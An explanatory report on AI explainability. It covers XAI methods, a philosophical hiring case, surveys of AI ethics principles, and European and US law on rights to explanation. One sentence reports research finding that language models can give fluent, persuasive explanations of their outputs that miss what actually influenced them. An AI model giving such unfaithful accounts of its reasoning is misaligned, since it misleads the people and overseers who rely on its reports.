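# Is There a Consensus on the Ethical and Social Values That AI Explanations Should Serve?

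## What is an AI explanation, and where do values enter it?

An AI explanation is an account, given to a person, of why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, employers to rank candidates and hospitals to help with diagnosis, so the person who wants the account may be an applicant, a recruiter, a doctor or a regulator. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, checks or regulates a system, or who feels its effects. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain a system's outputs to a given audience. Some authors call this interpretability, and usage has never settled. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces that label to a 2016 call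 for proposals from DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense.

What people want from an explanation depends partly on what they value. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the system treated her fairly. To answer her, the company would have to open another applicant's file, and that applicant may care more about privacy. Designers can build explanations around such values only if people agree on them closely enough, and "agree" can mean several things that are easily confused.

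### Opaque models and ways of explaining them

*Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines a model as opaque when even experts cannot robustly understand, in non-mathematical terms, why it generates particular outputs. A model can be opaque because it is complex or because its owner keeps it secret. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) mentions a model anyone can follow, which predicts diabetes risk from age, weight and body mass index. A model that learns from images or health records depends on so many interacting quantities that nobody can tell from them why it produced a given output. Explanation methods mostly address this complexity. When a firm refuses to show a model that people could otherwise understand, the remedy is disclosure.

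A feature-based explanation names the facts about a case that most affected the output. Tajouri and colleagues give a loan example using SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides a model's output among the facts it used. The applicant earns 900 a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice recently. The model's average risk score is 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the stable job subtracts 0.1, for a score of 0.8, which is above the bank's cut-off. The explanation is that the application failed because of the defaults and the low income.

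A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the output to change, for instance that the applicant would have gotten the loan with an income $5,000 higher. An example-based explanation presents a similar case that had the same outcome or a different one. A design explanation describes choices people made when building the system, such as which data to use, which features to measure or which objective to set.

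Many of these accounts are approximations that a second program produces after the decision. LIME, another common method, fits a straight-line model around one applicant's case and reports which factors mattered in that model. Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalisation. They point out that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the account that fits one applicant will not fit the next.

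### The case of Nora

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) uses an invented case. Nora, a competent candidate, applies for a job at company X. An algorithm trained to predict job performance from CVs recommends against her, and the company rejects her. Nora wants a true explanation, rather than a merely coherent one. Kasirzadeh distinguishes six kinds of answer. The first three in the table below concern Nora's own features, and the other three concern the design of the system. The wording in the table is illustrative.

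| Kind of explanation | What Nora might hear |
|---|---|
| Correlational | Short stays in past jobs go with low predicted performance, and yours were short. |
| Causal or counterfactual | Had you stayed two years longer in your last job, the system would have recommended you. |
| Example-based | Aron's CV is very like yours, but he stayed longer in his jobs, and he got the post. |
| Representational | The system describes each candidate by age, time in the last job, education and gender, and by nothing else. |
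| Training data | The system learned from the records of applicants under 24. |
| Mathematical and optimality | The designers set the system to pick people who are unlikely to quit. |

All six could be true at once. Kasirzadeh treats them as complementary and argues that most technical work has focused on the features of the individual case and neglected the design choices that determined how much weight those features had.

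Values enter first through the choice of features. A designer who describes a candidate by four measurements has to assume that these are the things that matter and that numbers capture them. Kasirzadeh imagines a society that has good reason to think Nora has shown unusual autonomy in overcoming hardship, and that this matters for the job. If autonomy is not one of the system's four features, people in that society will not accept an explanation based on those features.

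Smart and Kasirzadeh discuss an algorithm that US hospitals used to allocate extra care. The algorithm measured a patient's need by the cost of their past care. Because of unequal access and quality, care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and the algorithm treated this lower spending as lower need. A feature-based explanation that named past costs would have been correct but would have concealed the problem. Smart and Kasirzadeh therefore also propose socio-structural explanations, which cite the social conditions behind the data.

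Choosing the training data means deciding whose past should count as evidence about Nora. A system trained only on applicants under 24 learns different patterns from one trained on older applicants too. No evidence makes a prediction certain, so anyone who acts on one accepts some chance of being wrong and has to judge which mistake is worse. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) puts the point in terms of expected value: once decision-makers say how good or bad each kind of right and wrong decision is, those values determine a cut-off score.

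To use invented numbers, let *p* be the estimated chance that Nora would do the job badly, and suppose the company considers a bad hire three times as serious as turning away a good candidate. Hiring her then has an expected loss of 3*p* and rejecting her an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so rejection has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 1/4. A company that considers the two mistakes equally serious would reject her only if *p* were above 1/2. If *p* is 0.4, the first company rejects Nora and the second hires her, even though both use the same model and the same CV. A list of her features would not show that the decision depended on how the company weighed the two mistakes.

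Designers also choose the model's objective. A company that optimises for low turnover has decided that staying matters more than, say, originality. Such a choice can disadvantage one group more than another. In Smart and Kasirzadeh's hypothetical case, a hiring model takes 0.1 off a candidate's score for each year of a long career gap. Of the women, 40% have gaps, averaging two and a half years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. Designers cannot settle the choice by mathematics alone either. Kasirzadeh cites the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning algorithm does best on every problem, so picking one requires a view about what the problem is.

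All of this assumes that someone has already chosen to decide by statistics. Kasirzadeh contrasts Nora's case with that of a 96-year-old man in Rhode Island who faced a speeding charge in 2019 and told the court he had been driving his disabled son to the doctor. The judge called him a good man and dismissed the case. Whatever machines can now learn about such cases, somebody still has to decide whether a person's fate should depend on how similar people have behaved.

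The judgements are harder to notice in explanations that concern Nora's own features. Listeners can easily mistake a correlation for a cause. A causal explanation that mentions her ethnicity assumes that it makes sense to ask what would have happened had her ethnicity been different. Philosophers disagree about this, as much over what ethnicity is as over morals. An example-based explanation depends on whom the company compares her with, and it has to choose Aron over other people. This is an instance of the reference class problem in statistics, which arises because a person belongs to many groups at once and the choice of group affects the answer. Kasirzadeh also worries that a firm can pick a comparison that is easy to understand but hides the main factors.

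Kasirzadeh gathers these points into a framework of reasons, values and stakeholders. The reasons are the six kinds of explanation, and the values are the background judgements that make each of them acceptable or not. The stakeholders are the people who receive and assess explanations. Kasirzadeh adds ethicists, social scientists and philosophers to the usual list of developers, operators, examiners and decision subjects. Nobody needs all six explanations from a program that sorts dog photographs by breed, but the fuller set becomes useful for decisions about jobs or parole. The framework helps people find the value judgement they disagree about, but it contains no rule for who should prevail. Kasirzadeh leaves it to future experiments to test whether people judge an explanation differently once they know the values behind the system.

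### True, understandable and unacceptable

Suppose gender is one of the four features, and the true explanation of Nora's rejection is that she is a woman. She can understand this explanation, but Kasirzadeh holds that it is not a good one, because law and ethics do not justify treating gender as relevant to the decision. An earlier version of the argument, *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019), adds that when people reject an explanation in a sensitive case, this can reveal a moral mismatch between the giver and the receiver.

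The opposing view is that an explanation need only be accurate, and that values belong to the decision itself. This view descends from the value-free ideal, the doctrine that scientists should attend to epistemic values such as predictive accuracy and simplicity and leave social and ethical values to others. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), which favors including social considerations, describes the ideal as dominant in science and engineering since the 1950s.

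Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a program that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this program than without it, because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but they would learn nothing true about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. More recently, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that language models can produce fluent, persuasive explanations that miss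 what influenced their output.

Babic and colleagues place the values in the justification of a decision, which they argue is what matters morally. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Explanations are meant to give motivating reasons, while justifications give normative ones. Their example is a fully transparent rule for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this rule, but understanding it makes people trust it less. They also hold that people can trust a reliable, justifiable model that nobody can explain. Philosophers separately dispute whether such a model would give the people it makes decisions about what they are owed.

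The accuracy view seems stronger in the case of Nora's gender. "The system rejected you because you are a woman" reports a terrible reason for a rejection, but it is the explanation Nora needs because it shows her that she has grounds for complaint. A designer who screened out explanations that their audience would find unacceptable would screen out this one. Kasirzadeh's own diagnosis also supports the accuracy view, because it locates the fault in the system's use of gender. Tajouri and colleagues describe the reverse danger, in which an explanation appeals to a value that many people share but may hide the real motive. In their example, a company filters out applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to support the community.

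However, accuracy does not determine which reasons an explanation should give. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show this with a loan refusal notice that has room for two reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A bank's proposed method assigns 2 points to each factor in the pair, so the notice names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

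Both ways of ranking the reasons capture something true about the model. One suits a notice meant to apportion responsibility for the score, and the other suits a notice meant to help people find mistakes and improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues do not think the second is always better, because it fails in other cases. For example, when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one alone changes nothing, so the method gives neither any weight. The choice has to depend on the notice's purpose. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that small technical changes in method can introduce quite different assumptions about what an explanation is.

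Values should not affect how we check whether a statement about a model is true, but they are hard to keep out of the choice of which true statement to make. There is also a practical reason to include some justification in an explanation. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. If Nora knows that her career gap lowered her score, she can check the dates, but to argue that career gaps should not count, she needs to know why the company thought they should.

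### Values, pluralism and four kinds of agreement

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on making AI systems conform to human values and found that most never define "value" and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. But people can have preferences about things they don't consider important. An applicant may prefer a letter to a phone call, for example, without thinking the choice is important. A value is something that people consider worth protecting or promoting and that they cite as a reason for or against acting, such as fairness, privacy, safety or respect.

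Value monism is the view that one value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else, so a conflict between fairness and privacy is a question of how much each contributes to that value. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which nobody can reduce to one or rank once and for all. *The Specification Trap* (2025), drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argues that some conflicts therefore cannot be resolved without sacrificing something important. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues also include in pluralism the claim that values are relative to cultures, but a pluralist can believe that privacy and fairness matter everywhere and still find no common scale for weighing them.

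Pluralism also differs from disagreement. One person deciding alone can face a choice between two goods that can't be measured on one scale, and monists can disagree about what happiness is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws on the political philosopher John Rawls for the separate point that people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value, so a designer who builds AI on a single moral doctrine imposes it on people who reject it. Consensus therefore means agreement, well above 51% but short of unanimity, that is wide and stable enough for designers to rely on without overriding a substantial group.

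People can agree or disagree about four different things, and Nora's case has an example of each.

- Which values count. Nora, the recruiter and the regulator all say that hiring should be fair and should respect privacy.
- What the values mean. The recruiter thinks a fair system recommends men and women at the same rate. The regulator thinks it recommends *qualified* men and *qualified* women at the same rate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) regards each such measure as one person's or group's understanding of fairness.
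- Which value gives way in a conflict. Nora cannot judge whether the comparison with Aron was fair unless she sees his record, and Aron wants it kept private.
- What explanation the values require in a given case. Even if everyone lets fairness prevail, Nora may want to hear what she could change, while the regulator wants to know whose records the system learned from.

Agreement of one kind is poor evidence of agreement of another kind. If nine in ten survey respondents endorse fairness, they may still mean different things by it, and they may disagree about whether to publish Aron's CV for its sake. People who could never settle on a definition of fairness may still all accept that the company should tell Nora her career gap lowered her score.

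## Do the published principles for AI agree about explanation?

Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have published lists of ethical principles for AI, and most of these lists ask for some kind of transparency or explanation. Such lists predate current AI systems. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* mentions 13 principles of robot ethics that a European research network announced in 2004. But most of the lists appeared within a few years. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 such documents, of which 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Almost all are voluntary. They are the most obvious evidence that a consensus on values already exists, because they are easy to compare and count.

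### The case for a consensus

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an early count, used only six documents, all from well-known bodies. They included the Asilomar AI Principles (from a 2017 conference), the Montreal Declaration and a code proposed by a House of Lords committee. The six contain 47 principles in total, and Floridi and colleagues found the overlap "impressive and reassuring". Most of the principles fit under four headings that medical ethicists already use: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice.

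The rest concerned how AI systems work and who is responsible for the way they work. Floridi and colleagues combined these two questions into a fifth principle, explicability. They argue that the other four principles depend on it, because people need some understanding of what a system does to tell whether it does harm or treats people justly.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the contents of 84 documents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half of the documents, and no principle appeared in all of them. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard reviewed 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Corrêa and colleagues report that, in that review, fairness appeared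 in every document, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency and explainability in 94%. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and found privacy, accountability and fairness in 17 each.

The collection of 200 documents is larger and more varied, covering 37 countries and five languages. Its most common principles are much the same, with reliability and safety added. Transparency was outside the top ten in the documents from 2014 but first in those from 2018.

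Governments have also agreed on common texts. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. By then the Recommendation had 47 adherents, including the European Union. The OECD asks those who build and run AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with one and, "where feasible and useful", to give plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it. It also says that people harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it.

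UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member countries. The Recommendation states that people should know when an AI system has informed a decision about them and should be able to ask for an explanation. It adds that the right amount of transparency depends on context, because transparency can conflict with privacy, safety and security.

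Neither text is legally binding, but the UNESCO vote partly addresses the complaint that the reviews mostly count Western documents. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, the United States and the United Kingdom issued 34, and African and South American countries issued none. China, India and most African and South American countries belonged to UNESCO in 2021, though the United States did not.

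### How many of the documents ask for explanations?

The highest figures are for transparency, which includes more than explanation. Jobin and colleagues counted disclosure and communication as transparency, along with explainability, so a document could qualify by asking companies to announce that they use AI. Reviewers who counted explainability separately got lower figures. One such review, *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, covered 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019.

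| Review | Category that includes explanation | Documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | Explicability (intelligibility or accountability) | 6 of 6 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | Transparency and explainability | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Jobin and colleagues | Transparency, including disclosure and communication | 73 of 84 (87%) |
| Rudschies and colleagues | Explainability alone | 31 of 40 (78%) |
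| Hagendorff | Explainability or interpretability alone | 10 of 21 (48%) |

Some of the gap between the last two rows comes from how the reviewers counted. Hagendorff generally counted an issue only if a guideline spent at least a paragraph on it, whereas Rudschies and colleagues included passing mentions. So perhaps three-quarters of guidelines mention explainability, and about half discuss it at any length.

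The perfect score in the first row is partly a result of how the reviewers combined the principles. A European advisory group, which wrote one of the six texts, asked for "accountability", and the House of Lords committee asked for "intelligibility". Floridi and colleagues treat these as the same principle. But a company could tell Nora, the rejected job applicant, which manager is responsible for its hiring system without telling her how the system judged her.

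The five reviews are also not fully independent, because some cover the same documents. The 84 documents in the later review include all six that Floridi and colleagues compared, as well as their own paper, *AI4People*, which Hagendorff also counts. The reviews' similar results are therefore weaker evidence than similar results from five separate samples would be. Some of the repetition may also occur only because drafting committees read each other's work.

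### Who leaves explanation out

Rudschies and colleagues grouped the documents by issuer to find where they diverge. Their sample had 14 guidelines from public bodies, 14 from expert groups and 12 from private companies, all in English. Nearly every document mentions transparency (97.5% in one of their tables, 95% in another). The groups differ much more on explainability.

| Principle | Public bodies | Experts | Private companies | All 40 |
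|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 85.7% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Explainability | 92.9% | 85.7% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Freedom | 71.4% | 64.3% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Contestability | 50% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 40% |

Contestability means that a person subject to a decision can, in practice, challenge it and have it reconsidered. One company in twelve mentioned it. Only a quarter of the companies said that AI systems should be intelligible to the people who use or oversee them, compared with about two-thirds of the public bodies and experts. This matters for Nora because a private company rejected her, and companies are the group least likely to have promised her an explanation or a way to object.

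The difference on explainability is large, with six of the twelve companies mentioning it compared with 25 of the other 28 issuers. But twelve documents is a small number, Rudschies and colleagues picked their sample by judgement, and companies may write differently now from how they wrote in 2019. Priorities also differed in the larger collection, where Corrêa and colleagues found that governments most often called for transparency (89.5%), companies for reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups for fairness (88.2%).

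The four earlier reviews also disagree about which principles are central. Rudschies and colleagues compared them and found that justice and fairness was the only principle that all four treated as core. Explanation is not a core principle in all four because Hagendorff's top three are privacy, accountability and fairness.

Rudschies and colleagues think counting mentions is the wrong way to find core principles. A reviewer who counts usually sets a threshold, such as half of the documents, and a value that one group of issuers avoids can fall below it however much the others care about it. Freedom appears in 19 of the 40 documents, just under half, but in 19 of the 28 not issued by companies, or 68%. Whether freedom counts as common ground therefore depends on how many company documents the reviewer included.

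Counting mentions also favours principles that are easy to endorse. Hagendorff noticed that engineers have technical fixes for the most frequent ones, and Rudschies and colleagues add that companies tend to list what the law already requires. Fjeld's team reported that people often asked why sustainability was not more prominent in its results. The team explained that it had found too few mentions to make sustainability a theme, but the number of mentions does not show how important sustainability is.

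Omitting a principle is weak evidence of opposing it, though. Five of the twelve companies endorsed human rights in general, and those include freedom. Rudschies and colleagues suspect that commercial interest explains the omissions, which is plausible, but counting words cannot establish it. The count does show a risk for designers. One who worked only from the most common principles would protect Nora's privacy but might never consider giving her a way to challenge the decision, because contestability, at 40%, would not be among them.

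### The same word with different meanings

People can also agree on a word but disagree about what it means. Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued in 2019 that principles attract wide support partly because they are broad enough for different groups to interpret differently. They recommended that ethicists concentrate on conflicts between principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, published the same year, Brent Mittelstadt similarly warned against celebrating a consensus on high-level principles that conceals deep political and moral disagreement.

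Corrêa and colleagues give examples from two companies. The research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, says that systems should be understandable, that companies should explain decisions "when appropriate", and that users should know a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. The accounting and consulting firm PwC asks for more. Its guide requires that people be able to look "under the hood" at the model, explore its training data and see the reasoning behind each decision, with explanations adapted to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers.

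If Nora's company had adopted Tencent's version, it could have told her what the hiring system is for and where it tends to go wrong, decided that a personal explanation was not appropriate, and still kept its commitment. Under PwC's version, it would have had to give her the reasoning behind her own rejection in terms an applicant can follow. A reviewer would record both companies as supporters of transparency.

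The two texts also differ in their reasons for transparency. PwC wants to build trust in AI systems, while Tencent refers to people's right to know. These aims can conflict. An honest account of why Nora lost the job might make her trust the system less. A company that explains only to win trust would then have a motive to withhold that account, even though a right to know would require the company to give it to her.

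The variation goes well beyond these two. Jobin and colleagues found calls for companies to disclose, among other things, source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, who is responsible for it and how much money has gone into AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions. In one document, the drafters rejected the demand for understandable AI and proposed making sure that AI meets public expectations instead, so they disagreed with the others about whether people need an explanation at all. The meaning of "transparency" is no more settled now. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists three things that people call transparency, each under its own rules, and only one of them is the interpretability of the model.

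Most documents also don't specify which principle should give way when two conflict. Jobin and colleagues mention a conflict between collecting larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias and letting individuals control their own data. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports that critics, including Mittelstadt, make the same complaint about transparency and privacy. UNESCO's text acknowledges that conflict but leaves the resolution to the context. If Nora asks to see the file of Aron, the successful candidate, she can cite transparency and he can cite privacy, and both principles appear on nearly every list.

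The published principles agree on the importance of at least fairness, privacy and some form of transparency. Support for explanation is wide among governments and experts but patchy among companies. The documents agree much less on what the values mean, and hardly at all on which should prevail when they conflict. They mostly do not specify what explanation a particular person should get. Only 2% of the 200 documents include practical tools, and the OECD's phrase "where feasible and useful" leaves the judgement largely to whoever runs the system. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarises a review of 70 guidelines from 2022, which likewise found that they largely leave out how to apply principles to the use of technology.

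### What can vague principles do?

A defender of the principles can accept most of this and still argue that a shared vocabulary limits what people can say in their own defence. A company that has publicly committed to explainability cannot tell Nora that its reasons are none of her business. It has to argue that an explanation is not feasible or that it has already given her one, and outsiders can check both claims. Elizabeth Seger makes a related argument in her 2022 commentary *In defence of principlism in AI ethics and governance*. She concedes that high-level principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argues that they are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of the people who develop AI.

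This reply works only if the words rule something out. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example from Fjeld's review that suggests the words sometimes don't. By their account, a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards treats gathering more data than people have consented to as compatible with privacy, while an Indian government discussion paper says people should become aware enough to give effective consent. If both positions respect privacy, a commitment to privacy excludes very little. A commitment to explainability probably excludes a bit more, since it is hard to describe a refusal to answer as an explanation. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* finds little evidence that the documents have changed how people design AI systems.

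However, a broad principle can acquire a definite meaning over time, as one did in medicine. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) describes how respect for a patient's autonomy became the requirement of informed consent. The doctor or researcher must disclose the relevant information, and the patient must understand it and decide without undue pressure.

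Those conditions are still too general to follow. Hospital ethics committees, professional bodies and research review boards had to work out what to tell patients and how much understanding is enough. Their answers differed between emergency rooms and ordinary clinics, and decades later they are still revising the details. The Atlantic Council recommends making transparency in AI similarly specific by settling why it matters in a given setting, to whom an organisation owes it and what form it should take.

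Mittelstadt is less hopeful about the comparison with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and a long professional tradition and legal duties hold them to it. AI developers have much less of a tradition and far fewer legal duties, and their employers' interests may differ from those of the people their systems are used to assess. The principles for AI could therefore be as good as those of medicine and still achieve less.

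In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to AI experts at the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV (2026) also treated the problem as institutional. He said we already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI and now need institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear lines of accountability, so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and get a remedy for harm. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which organised the meeting, had produced its own list of principles, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Rome Call is the only document from a religious institution among the 200 that Corrêa and colleagues collected.

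The Pope is right that the principles have already been named, but "put into practice" understates the remaining work. The medical boards also had to settle what their principle meant, by deciding how much a patient must understand before consent is valid. An institution that oversees AI explanations would have to choose between versions of transparency like Tencent's and PwC's, and decide whether Nora may see any of Aron's file. It would also need the authority to enforce those choices when companies and applicants disagree. Legislatures and courts already have that authority, and some have begun to use it.

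## What explanations do legislators and courts require?

Several legislatures have made explanation a legal duty, mostly for decisions about credit, work and public services. The duties differ in who must explain, what they must disclose and what the recipient should be able to do with the explanation. European law is the most developed, because a court has had to interpret its wording.

### "Meaningful information" in European law

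The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how her data are used.

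None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding by itself. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR created no right to have a particular decision explained. Other lawyers disagreed, and the question stayed open until a dispute over a phone contract reached the EU's highest court.

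An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The firm appealed, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to disclose nothing further. It had sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", but in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not tell from this how the firm had arrived at her score.

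The firm disclosed nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to help it specify what the firm had to disclose. The expert listed the minimum, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answers.

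CK had good reason to want to check, because the operator had turned her down for insufficient credit standing, yet the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much the GDPR entitled her to know, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union first had to interpret "meaningful", the rule's central requirement. The wording differs between the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese texts require useful information, and the Romanian text requires relevant information. The Spanish and Polish words stress the information's importance, while the English and German words can mean either that people can understand it or that it has some value. European governments had adopted the rule with these differences in wording,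 and the judges later combined the meanings, which they treated as complementary.

The judges reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest a decision or give their view of it, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. They concluded that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The controller has this duty even if its system is complex.

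Under the judgment, neither a bare mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process is sufficient disclosure, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judgment suggests that the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would state how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. If they confirm that the firm's real profiling differed from the favourable result it sent her, the firm must also explain the difference.

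The expert and the Court wanted the explanation to serve different purposes. A statistician could use the formula, the values and the other scores to recalculate CK's score and find any mistake by the firm. A counterfactual would be far more useful to CK herself, but she could not tell whether it was true. This is a weakness because the firm's first account seems to have been wrong. The judges partly remedy it by letting an authority or a court see material that the person might not see.

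Austrian law denied people access to information, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It may limit the information but should not withhold all of it.

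Nora might need to see Aron's file to test an explanation of her rejection. Under this ruling, the company could not refuse just by citing Aron's privacy. It would have to submit the file to a judge, who might release all of it, part of it or none. The judgment requires explanation to be weighed against privacy and secrecy in each case, without ranking explanation above them, and forbids legislators to decide for every case at once.

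### Article 86 of the AI Act

Nora would first have to show that the GDPR provision covers her, and it may not if a recruiter genuinely reconsiders each of the system's recommendations. Still, the provision covers more than the phrase "solely automated" suggests. The law firm Arthur Cox describes a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. This is why CK could demand an explanation from the scoring firm.

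Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers decisions in which people take part. It applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for employment, education and access to essential services. A person has a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

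So Company X would have to tell Nora what part the recommendation played and what the decision was mainly based on. Article 86 does not mention the system's training data or objective, so she might never learn that the designers set it to favour people who stay in their jobs.

The date from which she can use this right is hard to establish. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not amend it, as its list of amendments skips from Article 77 to Article 95. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the rest of the Act became generally applicable. Nothing in the amended timetable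 exempts Article 86 from that date.

However, the right depends on rules that the EU did postpone. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the delayed part of Chapter III. Nora's lawyer could argue that Annex III already lists hiring systems by name, but the amended Article 111 makes that argument hard to sustain. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. This condition applies to every hiring system now in use.

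Article 86 is therefore in force but applies to almost nothing before December 2027. Some systems may stay exempt for longer. According to the European Parliament and Council, the exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an old hiring system as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

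### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is much older and covers only credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress amended it to make lenders give reasons to the people they refuse. Congress expected this to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances next time. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender may not simply tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

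By European standards, the duty requires little explanation. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" can be a sufficient reason, whereas the kind of counterfactual the European judges suggested would tell the applicant how much longer she needed to have worked.

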